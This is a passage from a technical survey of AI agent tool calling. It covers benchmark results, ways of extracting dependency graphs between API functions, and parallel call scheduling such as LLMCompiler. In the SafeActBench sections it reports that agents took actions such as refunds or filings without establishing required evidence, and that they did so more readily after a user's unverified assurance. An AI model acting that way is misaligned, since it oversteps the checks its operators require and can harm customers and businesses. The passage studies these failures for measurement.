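Workflows can also fail partway through. In one example, Claude Opus 5 had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a deadline task and close the filing. It submitted the report and completed the next two steps, passing the right identifiers between them, but the system then refused the call to close the filing because the agent hadn't established which legal rule applied. Depending on the pair, agents carried out at least one action but failed to complete the workflow properly in 12% to 33% of linear cases and 10% to 29% of graph-shaped ones.

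The scoring is strict, and some failures are less serious than they sound. In the no-action cases, most failing agents made no writes but stopped before they had finished investigating. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed the investigation and correctly issued no refund, but failed because it reported the refund as blocked instead of deferring the decision.

The rates also depend on which evidence the researchers chose to require. To check these requirements, two annotators independently worked out the prerequisites for 120 cases and agreed 93% of the time on whether a given fact was necessary. Reviewers then examined 300 decisions from the agents' runs and disagreed with the automatic scorer on five. So the scorer seems to apply the requirements accurately, although a real company might not insist on all of them.

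### Knowing the rule and following it

The agents did far better when they only had to judge an action. To rule out differences between the cases, Lin and colleagues gave three pairs the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. In the static form, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action. In the interactive form, it had to find the evidence and write the action itself:

| Model and harness | Judged correctly | Carried out correctly |
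|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% |

All 100 proposed actions were correct, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100%. But the agents also rejected all 24 faulty actions in a separate check.

A second comparison gave agents the proposed action, both with the evidence supplied and without it, and scored only their decision to allow, block or defer the action. The gap was much smaller. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100% with the evidence supplied and 94.9% when it had to find the evidence. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better when it had to find the evidence, partly because it gave fewer invalid answers. The gap may have shrunk because agents no longer had to write the action, or because the scoring no longer required a complete investigation.

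### When the evidence is missing

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, so the agent could no longer establish that the action was allowed. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash in their makers' harnesses. Without the record, the agents acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half the runs.

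In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted despite a missing record, it had called the function that normally returns that kind of record, though not necessarily for the missing one. A test that only checks whether the agent called the function would pass many of these runs, even though an empty result doesn't meet the prerequisite.

In 22 of the cases, the researchers instead changed a record so that it ruled out the action. This reduced the share of runs in which the agent acted by 55 to 70 percentage points. The agents seem to respond more strongly to evidence against an action than to a lack of evidence for it, although a later comparison in the Inspect harness didn't clearly confirm this.

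The researchers also tried changing how they presented the missing evidence. These are the numbers of runs, out of 43, in which the agent acted:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Record missing, relevant results handed to the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Record missing, user says someone has checked it and it's fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |
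| Record missing, task marked urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 (of 42) |
| Record missing, warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The user's claim was the only change that clearly reduced actions for all three models, even though it encouraged the agent to go ahead. The claim may draw attention to the specific missing record, while the general warning doesn't. This result also fits the simulated bank calls, in which agents resisted callers who cited a manager's authority. The warning had no clear effect, so adding a sentence like that to the system prompt probably isn't enough.

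Lin and colleagues also gave agents more help with the investigation. In one version, the harness collected records and organized them in a graph before workflows with several actions. Overall success rose in all ten pairs, but by no more than 1 point in seven of them. The large exception was GLM-5.2 in ZCode, whose success on linear workflows rose from 12.1% to 58.0%. In another, the agent had to list its open questions and choose its own lookups. This raised Claude Opus 5's success on single actions from 60.3% to 66.4% but lowered it on graph-shaped workflows from 65.9% to 39.4%. So missing evidence was a major problem for GLM-5.2, but supplying more of it didn't fix most of the other models' failures.

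### Why these rates can't be averaged

The figures above have different denominators. The 5% for GPT-5.4 is a share of all runs, the 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is a share of runs with an attempted action, and the 8% to 17% in *Near-Miss* is a share of runs with writes. They also count different events. The 5% covers calls that couldn't run, while most of the early actions in SafeActBench could presumably have run if the evidence had been there.

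The same model can get very different results on similar tasks. Kang and colleagues and Rezaeian and colleagues both ran GPT-5.4 as a plain ReAct agent on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. The combined success rate was 75%, calculated from Kang and colleagues' results, while Rezaeian and colleagues report 43%. They used different versions of the benchmark, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, and probably different prompts and settings. Neither paper explains the gap, which is larger than most differences between models.

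Results also depend on the harness. On the interactive SafeActBench cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did 4.4 points better in its maker's harness than in Inspect, while GLM-5.2 did 6.8 points worse. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the average difference was only 2.8 points, but the two harnesses led to different outcomes in 134 of 570 cases.

Failure rates on the same benchmark also vary widely between models. On the basic multi-turn tasks of BFCL, *Close the Loop* (2025) reports success rates of 81.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.5% for GPT-5.2. When a required value was missing from the request, the rates fell to 58.0%, 56.5% and 27.5%. SafeActBench has some of the most recent results, but they don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they may already be out of date for the best models.

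Researchers also choose difficult tasks on purpose. In ToolSandbox, 85% of scenarios belong to at least one of the harder categories, and more than a quarter of the cases in SafeActBench call for no action. A shop's requests will have a different mix. Suppose 90% of its requests are simple and the agent handles 95% of them correctly, while the other 10% are complicated and the agent handles 40% of them correctly. The agent's overall success rate is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, compared with 67.5% if the two kinds of request were equally common.

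## Extracting a dependency graph

Someone who knows the shop's rules could draw the refund's eight arrows by hand in a few minutes. With more functions this becomes impractical. AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps such as Amazon, Venmo and Spotify, has 457 functions, so there are 208,392 possible arrows between them. Developers therefore look for arrows in material that already exists, and each source suits different kinds of dependency:

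| Source of arrows | What it can find | What it tends to miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output fields in API descriptions | data dependencies | all state and policy dependencies |
| A model that reads the documentation | data dependencies, and others that the text mentions | anything nobody wrote down |
| Test calls | data dependencies that work in practice | policy dependencies, because the service accepts the call anyway |
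| Manuals and process models | policy dependencies | the difference between a rule and a usual order |
| Past traces | any order that successful runs share | rules that agents often break; it also adds habits |

### Matching outputs to inputs

Software testers worked on this problem before agents existed. Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2019) built *RESTler*, a program that looks for bugs in web services by sending them sequences of requests. It reads a service's OpenAPI description, which lists the service's requests with their inputs and outputs in a standard format, and looks for values that one request returns and another takes. For example, if one request creates a blog post and returns its ID, a request that edits a post by ID should come after it. If the service refuses a request after a certain sequence, RESTler avoids that combination in later tests.

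Matching works well for the refund. The seven functions return six values and take ten inputs, which makes 53 pairs of an output and an input from different functions. Requiring the same type still leaves 41 pairs, because nearly all the inputs and outputs are strings. Requiring the same name as well leaves 8, all correct. These give the graph's six data arrows, plus the redundant A→F.

Real documentation is rarely this clear. In one set of functions for the book site Goodreads, looking up a book returns both an `author_id` and an `author_legacyId`, while the function that lists an author's books takes an `authorID`. The documentation doesn't specify which of the two it means. Many function descriptions, like the sample description of `issue_refund` near the start, also omit outputs, so there is nothing to match with other functions' inputs.

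Even perfect matching can't find G→E or C→E, because matching detects only values that pass from one call to the next, and state and policy dependencies have no such value. `unlock_account` returns nothing that another call takes. `get_refund_policy` returns the refund rules, but `issue_refund` has no field for them.

API authors can also declare an order themselves. The OpenAPI Initiative, which maintains the OpenAPI format, published version 1.0 of a companion format called Arazzo in 2024. An Arazzo file describes a workflow as a list of steps. Part of the refund could look like this:

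```yaml
workflowId: refund_duplicate
steps:
  - stepId: policy
    operationId: get_refund_policy
  - stepId: charges
    operationId: list_charges
    outputs:
      charge_id: $response.body#/charge_id
  - stepId: refund
    operationId: issue_refund
    requestBody:
      payload:
        charge_id: $steps.charges.outputs.charge_id
```

The last line declares B→E, and the position of the `policy` step puts C before E. Authors can also specify what counts as success for a step and where to go if it fails, which covers some control dependencies. But the steps form an ordered list, so this file also puts C before B, and a program reading it can't determine which order is required, C before B or C before E. Version 1.0 has a `dependsOn` field, but it connects whole workflows instead of steps.

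### Two million pairs in In-N-Out

*In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) is the most careful attempt to find data dependencies. Two software developers, each with more than five years' experience, labeled the links among 550 functions. Of these, 457 come from AppWorld. The other 93 are real web APIs, 38 from an early version of NESTFUL and 55 that the researchers added.

The developers couldn't look at every pair of an output and an input, so the researchers filtered the pairs first. They removed pairs with incompatible types and, for NESTFUL, pairs from unrelated subjects, such as coronavirus statistics and music. They then compared the two fields' names and descriptions using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Finally, they used GPT-4o mini to score how plausible each remaining link was, based on the documentation of both functions.

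| | AppWorld | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|
| All possible pairs | 1,916,351 | 279,928 |
| Left after comparing types, subjects and wording | 428,040 | 73,526 |
| Left after GPT-4o mini's scores, for expert labelling | 48,757 | 3,066 |
| Strong links | 15,623 | 1,011 |
| Weak links | 17,231 | 928 |

A link is strong if the output always provides what the input requires and people would naturally use it that way. For example, logging in to Amazon returns an access token that the function for viewing an order requires. A link is weak if it works only sometimes, as when the text of a note happens to contain an email address. The developers rejected links that would work but make no sense, such as searching the user's friends for an email address to use in a password reset, which requires the user's own address.

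The two developers initially disagreed on 19% of the AppWorld pairs and 28% of the NESTFUL pairs, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. So even experts often can't tell from documentation alone whether one function provides input to another.

The filters may have removed some real links. The researchers inspected 100 discarded pairs from each set and found none that a developer would realistically use, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. For AppWorld, that would mean about 56,000 wrongly discarded pairs, more than all the links the developers found. The true number is probably much lower, since the researchers chose cutoffs that kept every link used in the benchmarks' own solutions.

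An arrow in this graph also means only that one function can supply a value to another, whereas an arrow in the refund graph means that one call must wait for another. On average, 32 functions can supply an input to each AppWorld function, and an agent doesn't need to call all 32 first.

### Asking a model to build the graph

Lee and colleagues then tested whether language models could do the developers' work. Each model read the documentation of two functions and classified a pair of fields as a strong link, a weak link or no link. The test had 100 pairs of each type from each set of functions, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

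| Model | Training on labelled pairs | NESTFUL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 70.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | same set of functions | 76.3% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | the other set | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 39.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | same set of functions | 76.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the other set | 72.3% | 52.3% |

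When trained and tested on pairs from the same set, a 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. But a developer with a new set of services has no labelled pairs from it, so the results for training on one set and testing on the other are more relevant. In that test, Qwen2.5-32B got a third of the AppWorld pairs wrong. These models are all old, and newer ones may do better.

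When the researchers ran the models over all the labelled pairs in the set they weren't trained on, the models mostly missed links in AppWorld and mostly added them in NESTFUL. In AppWorld, 46% of the strong links between different apps were missed, compared with 18% within an app. In NESTFUL, 48% of the unrelated pairs within a service were labelled as strong links. For example, the model linked a flight service's `entity_id` to its `sky_id`, presumably because the two look alike.

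Liu, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge*, report better results for models without such training. They had models propose dependencies between pairs of tools, then had a model check the proposals. They compared the results with 1,500 dependencies from the solutions in ToolBench, a benchmark of web APIs. GPT-4o found 80.5% of these dependencies, and 90.7% of the ones it proposed were correct. Claude 4 found 88.1%, but only 79.9% of the ones it proposed were correct.

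In *In-N-Out*, GPT-4o was right only 42% of the time on AppWorld. The test differs enough from Liu and colleagues' to explain much of this low score. Liu and colleagues asked whether one tool depends on another, while the *In-N-Out* questions were about individual fields and covered only pairs that had already passed three filters, which removed the easy negatives. The ToolBench comparison is also flawed because it counts a real dependency as an error if no benchmark solution uses it.

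Yue and colleagues used this approach on a much larger scale to build ParaAgent's graph of 50,011 tools, which they used to reward good plans in training. A program first shortlisted pairs with compatible schemas and similar descriptions. Three models (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) then voted on whether either tool depends on the other, and GPT-5.1 broke ties. Pairs with a combined score above 0.7 got an arrow. The 3,366,913 judgments produced 147,503 arrows, 29% of them hard. About a third of the tools (16,991) have no arrows.

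The 50,011 tools allow about 2.5 billion possible arrows, and more than 99% of them never reached the models. This probably affects state dependencies most, because the shortlist depends on schemas and wording, while a hard arrow can represent a change of state as well as a value. If two tools share a state but no fields, like `unlock_account` and `issue_refund`, the pair could be dropped before any model considers it.

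### What agents gain from the graph

To find out whether a graph of data dependencies helps, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a function with a missing input and asked which other function could supply it. A search first picked the five functions whose descriptions best matched the missing input, and the model chose one of them. When the right function belonged to the same service, the model chose it about 80% of the time in both NESTFUL and AppWorld. When it belonged to a different service, the rate fell to 38% in NESTFUL and 6% in AppWorld.

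With a graph, the search put the functions that have an arrow to the target at the top of its list. The model then chose the right function more often:

| | NESTFUL | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| Graph from a model trained on the other set | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| Graph from the expert labels | 79.9% | 82.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, automatic graphs recover 90% of the experts' advantage. That is right for NESTFUL here (93%), but on AppWorld they recovered only 62%.

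On AppWorld, the search caused nearly all the errors. Without a graph, it included the right function among its five candidates only 58.6% of the time, but when it did, the model almost always chose that function. So the graph helped mainly by adding the right function to the candidates, much as searching again before each step helped Claude 4 in TRAJECT-Bench.

A model may still have trouble using a graph in its context. In another test, GPT-4o mini had to pick groups of functions that fit together in a given pattern. For chains of three AppWorld functions, the expert graph raised the share of correct groups from 41.2% to 81.2%. For groups of five in which separate calls feed into a later one, the share rose only from 6.2% to 23.4%, even though the prompt listed the correct connections.

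The researchers also tried an automatic graph on τ-bench. They had to write down by hand what each function returns, because the documentation didn't include it. Then they added a note to each input about which function supplies it, and ran the same agents with and without the notes:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, with notes | Retail, original | Retail, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
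| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0% | 26.0% | 37.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.9% | 62.6% |

In one case, the agent needed the passenger's date of birth to book a flight. Without the notes, it used the flight's departure date instead. With a note that `get_user_details` returns the date of birth, it called that function first and used the right date.

The overall gains are small, though. With the notes, GPT-4o completed five more of the 50 airline tasks and two more of the 115 retail tasks, which could partly be luck. Lee and colleagues point out that only 56% of the failures in the original τ-bench study came from wrong arguments or wrong information. The rest were mostly wrong decisions and half-finished requests, which a graph of data dependencies can't do much to prevent.

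### Adding conditions and effects

*HyperAgent* tries to capture the dependencies that field matching misses by adding preconditions and effects, similar to those in STRIPS, to the In-N-Out graph of AppWorld. GPT-4o proposes them from each function's documentation. The researchers then pair effects with preconditions, GPT-4o filters the pairs, and human experts approve the ones that remain.

In the refund example, this method could find G→E if the documentation of `issue_refund` mentions that the account must be unlocked. It would probably miss C→E, because the rule about reading the policy belongs to the shop and would not normally appear in the payment service's documentation.

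HyperAgent also addresses the problem that an arrow in the graph may mean only that one function can supply something another needs. While the agent works, a program lists the next function's unmet inputs and conditions. It adds functions that can supply them, then checks what those functions need, repeating until nothing is missing. This reduces the graph of everything that could be useful to a much smaller one for the current task.

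A plain ReAct agent with GPT-4o completed 48.8% of AppWorld's normal test tasks. The paper gives two different figures for HyperAgent with the same model, 63.1% and 67.1%. Either would be a large improvement, but the graph may account for only part of it, because HyperAgent also plans subtasks and checks each one after running it. Removing the graph from the planning stage did lower the success rate.

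### Running the calls

Documentation can be wrong, so another option is to run the functions and see whether they fit together. Min, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *GOAT*, do this after cheaper checks have removed most of the candidates:

1. A model extracts the inputs and outputs of each function from its documentation. A program then draws an arrow from every function's output to every input of every other function.
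2. An embedding model compares the descriptions, and the program removes arrows with very low similarity. The cutoff is deliberately loose, because a real arrow that disappears at this stage can't come back.
3. A language model reads both functions' documentation and decides whether the output could plausibly fill the input. This takes one model call per arrow.
4. A language model makes up arguments for the first function and runs it. It then fills the second function's input from the actual result, runs that too, and judges whether the second call makes sense as a continuation. This takes three model calls and about two API calls per arrow.

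Min and colleagues use the finished graph to generate practice tasks for training agents. They pick up to four connected functions, run them in a valid order, and then have a model write a request that those calls would answer. On a test with several tools, training on these tasks raised Llama-3-8B's score for choosing functions from 9.7 to 59.4 out of 100, but its success rate rose only from 7.2% to 12.3%.

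Test calls can remove arrows that look plausible but don't work. Lee and colleagues decided against test calls because many web APIs are outdated or inaccessible, and because a call can succeed even with the wrong kind of value. For example, if charges and orders both have short numeric IDs, `issue_refund` may well accept an order number that happens to match a charge.

GOAT tests only whether an output fits an input, so it can't find G→E. A developer could find it by trying the refund on a locked account, unlocking the account and trying again. If only the second attempt works, the refund depends on the unlocking. This kind of experiment wouldn't reveal C→E, because the payment service issues the refund whether or not anyone has read the policy. The developer would also need a test copy of the payment service, because experiments on the live one could move real money.

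### Manuals and process models

Policy dependencies come from the organization's own rules, so the best place to look for them is its written documentation. MANTRA, for example, models a manual by listing each function's preconditions and effects. Liu and colleagues combine their tool graph with a graph of documents such as operating procedures. Their arrows between tools still mean only that one tool can use the other's output, so the LLM has to identify any policy dependencies from the text of the documents.

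Some companies have drawn their procedures as flowcharts in a standard format called BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation). For example, a flowchart might show that a purchasing department creates an order, then records the delivery, then enters the supplier's invoice. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) uses 14 such processes to guide an agent. The flowcharts give the order of the tasks, and the published descriptions of the study's 42 services, which come from four public collections, list the data used. Neither includes both, so Khan and Farea wrote 45 links by hand to connect them.

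One author rewrote 12 of the 45 links from scratch in 205 minutes, and all 12 matched the originals. At the typical rate, writing all 45 would take about 14 hours. A language model could do much of this work. It proposed 53 links, including 42 of the 45, so a person would have to remove 11 and add 3.

Khan and Farea compared an agent that had this graph with one that only searched the service descriptions. Both used a model with 30 billion parameters and a simulated service:

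| | With the process graph | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (81 requests, three runs each) | 38.7% | 10.3% |
| Invalid calls per run on the same requests | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| Runs with an invalid call, among runs with a write (56 other requests) | 3 of 101 | 100 of 127 |

The graph's advantage in the last row has little to do with the order of calls. A call counted as invalid if it used a data collection, field or code that doesn't exist. The researchers wrote those 56 requests to need specific codes, such as "NB" for a standard purchase order. The graph listed the valid codes, but the search results didn't. When the researchers added the code lists to the search results as plain text, the agent stopped inventing codes, and the number of runs with an invalid call fell to 59 of 128. The remaining gap comes mostly from other details in the graph, such as which fields are required.

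The test is also partly circular because the simulated service checked calls against the same descriptions and code lists that went into the graph, so an agent that copied from the graph would pass. A real service might have rejected some of those calls for other reasons. The agent with the graph also made no call in 45 of its 168 runs on these requests, compared with 19 for the other agent.

The difference in completed tasks is more relevant, but it has several possible causes. The search-only agent attempted no reads or writes in 173 of its 243 runs, compared with 78 for the agent with the graph. On an earlier set of 26 requests, the search-only agent completed more tasks (29.5% against 19.2%), though the difference could be due to chance.

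The best evidence that the process order itself matters comes from a simpler test of whether the system finds the right data collections. On 74 requests that didn't name the later steps, following the process arrows raised the share of correct collections that appeared in the top three results from 67.5% to 73.2%. Without the arrows between tasks, the improvement disappeared. But the improvement is small and isn't statistically significant after correcting for running two tests. The same author wrote both the links and the correct answers.

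Like an Arazzo file, a flowchart shows an order of steps but not which parts of that order are rules and which are habits. Khan and Farea also ignored the points where a flowchart branches, so their graph omits control dependencies such as "issue the refund only if the policy allows it".

### Learning from past traces

If an agent or a person has done a task many times, the traces of those runs contain information about the order. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, grades the arrows that one can get from a trace by the evidence for them:

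- An observed arrow connects two calls that the trace shows using the same thing, such as a file or a database row.
- A declared arrow comes from extra logging, which records what each call read and wrote.
- An inferred arrow rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each call used everything before it.

For a run with n calls, that last assumption produces n(n − 1)/2 arrows. The refund would have 21 arrows instead of 8, and only one of the 38 valid orders would remain.

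Observed arrows also need a rule for which earlier calls to connect. For τ-bench, Zhao connects each write to every earlier database read. In the trace A, B, C, D, G, E, F, this draws arrows to the refund, E, from A, B, C and D, if all four count as reads. It finds C→E but also adds D→E, which would make the refund wait for the customer's contact preference. It misses G→E because G is a write. For τ²-bench, the rule connects each call to the latest earlier call that produced an identifier it uses. This would find B→E but miss C→E and G→E.

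An observed arrow shows only that two calls touched the same data, and the agent may have ignored what it read. Zhao tested whether such arrows carry useful information by using four summary numbers, such as the length of the longest chain, to predict which runs fail. On three of six collections of traces, these predictions were better than predictions based on the run's size alone. But they were about equally good when Zhao rewired the arrows so that each call had the same number of prerequisites but different ones. A graph can therefore seem useful even when its arrows point to the wrong calls. This doesn't prove that the original arrows were wrong, since two of the four numbers can't change under the rewiring.

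Comparing several traces gives better results than reading one. If two calls appear in both orders in successful runs, neither has to wait for the other. Take these two valid traces of the refund:

- C, A, B, G, E, D, F
- A, D, G, B, C, E, F

Of the 21 pairs of calls, 8 change order between the traces and 13 don't. Five of the 13 follow from the others (A comes before E because A comes before B and B before E). Removing those five leaves the eight arrows of the refund graph, including the state and policy dependencies that matching can't find.

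Real traces rarely show the dependencies this clearly. An agent with fixed habits may produce the same order every time, and then all 21 pairs look like dependencies. Missing a real dependency is worse. If a refund is logged as successful even though the agent read the policy afterwards, C and E appear in both orders and the arrow C→E disappears. Agents often break policy in runs that end well, so a developer should check the traces against the policy before learning from them, but that check requires already knowing the policy dependencies.

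### Working with an incomplete graph

*GTool* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph by drawing an arrow between each pair of consecutive calls in past traces, then trains a model to handle the graph's errors. The trace A, B, C, D, G, E, F gives six arrows. Three are real dependencies (A→B, G→E and E→F), and the other three reflect only the usual order of calls. The graph also misses five real dependencies. More traces would add some of these, along with more false arrows.

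The method then works as follows:

1. For each user request, a program adds a node for the request to the graph, with an arrow from every tool to it.
2. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbors, condenses the graph into a list of numbers for the request.
3. A language model receives these numbers together with the request and the names of the tools, and writes a plan.
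4. During training, the program hides some of the arrows at random. The language model has to answer whether there is an arrow between two given tools, as well as writing correct plans.

Only the graph network changes during training. Because it has to reconstruct hidden arrows from the tools' descriptions and the rest of the graph, it should learn to guess arrows that the traces missed. Chen and colleagues report that GTool still performs well when 90% of the dependencies are missing. One weakness is that the training uses pairs without an arrow as negative examples, which can include real dependencies that never appeared in the traces.

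The benefit also depends on the language model. On a benchmark of everyday tasks, GTool with Llama-2-7B scored 0.84 out of 1 for correct links between tools, compared with 0.31 for the best other method. With the newer Qwen3-14B, the gap was only 0.88 to 0.83. On the ToolE benchmark, Qwen3-14B did slightly better with a plain prompt than with GTool. Because GTool gives the model a list of numbers instead of arrows between tools, a harness can't use that list to check whether a call's prerequisites are met.

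### Missing and needless arrows

Every method above makes mistakes. A stricter cutoff leaves out more arrows that should be there, and a looser one adds more needless arrows, so a developer often has to choose which mistake to risk. The refund example shows how much their consequences differ.

These timings assume that the harness starts each call as soon as its prerequisites finish, and they ignore the time the model takes. With the correct graph, A and C start immediately. B, D and G start when A finishes, at 0.4 s. B takes longest, so E starts at 1.2 s and ends at 2.4 s, and F finishes at 2.7 s.

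Suppose the extraction missed C→E. The graph still looks fine in testing, because the policy arrives at 0.6 s and the refund doesn't start until 1.2 s. But if the policy service is slow one day and takes 2 s, the refund still goes out at 1.2 s instead of waiting until 2 s as it would with the arrow. The agent doesn't yet know whether the policy allows the refund, and no error appears.

Suppose instead that the extraction added a needless arrow, G→B, so that the agent lists the charges only after it has unlocked the account. B now starts at 0.7 s instead of 0.4 s, and the task takes 3.0 s. The arrow adds 0.3 s to every run but does no other harm here.

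If the shop handles 10,000 refunds and the policy service is slow for one in 1,000, the needless arrow adds a total of 50 minutes of waiting across all customers. With the missing arrow, 10 refunds go out before anyone has read the policy. Most of these may be allowed anyway, but the shop would probably accept the delay to avoid the ones that aren't.

A missing G→E or B→E arrow usually leads to an error. A missing policy arrow is the hardest to notice, and most extraction methods can't find policy dependencies.

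Needless arrows can do more damage when a harness treats them as general rules. If it enforces G→B for every task, an agent that only needs to show a customer their charges must unlock the account first, so a harmless read requires a write. If the graph also contains the needless arrow B→G, neither call can ever start.

As a reasonable compromise, a developer can drop doubtful arrows that lead to a read, because the agent can repeat a read that came too early, and keep those that lead to a write until someone who knows the rules has reviewed them. In the refund example, that means reviewing the arrows into only three of the seven calls.

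## Scheduling calls in series and in parallel

A harness can use a dependency graph to run independent calls in parallel and hold each call until its prerequisites have finished. Once the graph exists, a short program can decide when to start each call, without using a language model.

### Starting each call as soon as it is ready

The program works as follows:

1. For each call, count the arrows that point to it. This is its number of unmet prerequisites.
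2. Start every call with a count of zero.
3. When a call succeeds, subtract one from the count of every call it has an arrow to. Start any call whose count reaches zero.
4. Stop when all calls have finished. If some calls are left but nothing is running, either a call failed or the graph contains a loop of calls that wait for each other.

Arthur Kahn published this way of counting in 1962. In the refund, A and C start at zero, B, D and G at one, F at two and E at three:

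| Time | What happens | Effect on the counts | Calls that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | the task begins | | A, C |
| 0.4 s | A finishes | B, D and G fall to 0 | B, D, G |
| 0.6 s | C finishes | E falls to 2 | |
| 0.7 s | G finishes | E falls to 1 | |
| 0.9 s | D finishes | F falls to 1 | |
| 1.2 s | B finishes | E falls to 0 | E |
| 2.4 s | E finishes | F falls to 0 | F |
| 2.7 s | F finishes | | |

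In series, the same seven calls would take 4.1 s. No schedule can take less than 2.7 s, because A, B, E and F must run one after another and together take 2.7 s. Making B faster would therefore shorten the task, but making D faster would not, because D could take up to 2.0 s instead of 0.5 s without delaying anything.

A simpler method is to run the calls in waves, starting each wave only when the previous one has finished. The refund then has four waves (A and C; B, D and G; E; F) and takes 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.9 s. The extra 0.2 s comes from B, which waits for C without depending on it. This matters more when one call is slow. If the policy service takes 2 s, the waves take 4.3 s, compared with 3.5 s when each call starts as soon as it can.

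Step 3 depends on whether a call succeeded, which can be unclear after a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* proposes wrapping each call in a check that it had its intended effect. If `issue_refund` times out, the harness would check whether the refund was issued before releasing `send_notice` or retrying the call.

### When only a few calls can run at once

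Services often limit how many requests a client can have open. Suppose the shop's harness can run two calls at a time. A and C start together, and B takes A's place at 0.4 s. When C finishes at 0.6 s, both D and G are ready, but only one of them can start:

- If G goes first, it finishes at 0.9 s. D runs next, E starts at 1.2 s, and the task still takes 2.7 s.
- If D goes first, G can't start until 1.1 s and finishes at 1.4 s. E has to wait for it, and the task takes 2.9 s.

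G should go first because G, E and F together take 1.8 s, while D and F take only 0.8 s. A sensible rule is to start the ready call that begins the chain that takes longest. This rule doesn't always find the best schedule, and no known efficient method does, because the general problem is NP-hard. With seven calls, though, a program can try every valid order.

Even a poor choice does limited damage, as long as the harness never leaves a slot empty while a call is ready. Ronald Graham proved this in the 1960s. Let W be the total time of all the calls, L the time of the longest chain, and m the number of calls that can run at once. The total time T then satisfies:

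T ≤ W/m + (1 − 1/m) × L

Whenever at least one of the m slots is empty, every ready call is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The time with at least one empty slot therefore totals at most L, and all m slots are busy the rest of the time.

For the refund with two slots, the bound is 4.1/2 + 2.7/2 = 3.4 s. The worst schedule this harness could produce starts D and G before B and takes 3.2 s.

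### The model's own time

These timings leave out the model, which often takes longer than the services. Suppose each response from the model takes 2 s:

| How the agent works | Responses | Model time | Service time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per response | 8 | 16 s | 4.1 s | 20.1 s |
| One wave per response | 5 | 10 s | 2.9 s | 12.9 s |
| All the reads in one plan, then all the writes in another | 3 | 6 s | 3.0 s | 9.0 s |
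| All seven calls in one plan | 2 | 4 s | 2.7 s | 6.7 s |

Each count includes the final answer to the customer. A response with seven calls would take longer to generate than one with a single call, so the real differences would be somewhat smaller. Even so, most of the saving comes from making fewer requests to the model, and running the calls in parallel saves at most 1.4 s.

The fastest option is seriously flawed because the model writes the refund call before seeing the policy or the charges. The arrow C→E makes the harness wait for the policy, but no one reads it before the refund goes out. The harness would also need a way to identify the duplicate among the listed charges. The plan that stops after the reads takes 2.3 s longer, but it lets the model read the results before deciding whether the policy allows a refund and which charge is the duplicate.

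### LLMCompiler

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, introduced much of this design for language models. They first posted the paper in December 2023. Their system, LLMCompiler, has three parts:

1. A planner, which is a language model, writes a numbered list of calls. Where a call needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder such as `$1`.
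2. A dispatcher, which is an ordinary program, starts each call as soon as the results it needs are in, and replaces the placeholders with the real values.
3. An executor runs the calls at the same time.

In this notation, the four reads of the refund would look roughly like this:

```
1. find_customer(email)
2. get_refund_policy(country)
3. list_charges($1)
4. get_contact_preference($1)
```

The dispatcher can start the first call while the planner is still writing the third. On one set of tasks with slow tools, this reduced the average time from 21.7 s to 16.7 s.

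Sometimes the right calls depend on results that the planner can't predict. The executor then sends the results back, and the planner writes a new list. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In each round, the system proposes partial solutions, scores them, keeps the best and plans the next round from those. With GPT-4, the system was 2.89 times as fast as Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, and solved 75% of the games, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts.

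The other main tests compared LLMCompiler with a ReAct agent, which makes one call at a time. HotpotQA questions compare two things and need two independent searches. Movie recommendation needs eight. ParallelQA has 113 questions that combine searches with arithmetic, such as whether Stanford and UCLA together would have more Nobel laureates than Berkeley. These are the accuracies, with the speedup over ReAct in brackets:

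| Task | Model | ReAct | OpenAI's parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.5% | 62.1% (1.61×) | 62.0% (1.80×) |
| HotpotQA | LLaMA-2 70B | 54.4% | not available | 57.8% (1.40×) |
| Movies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5% | 77.0% (2.76×) | 77.1% (3.74×) |
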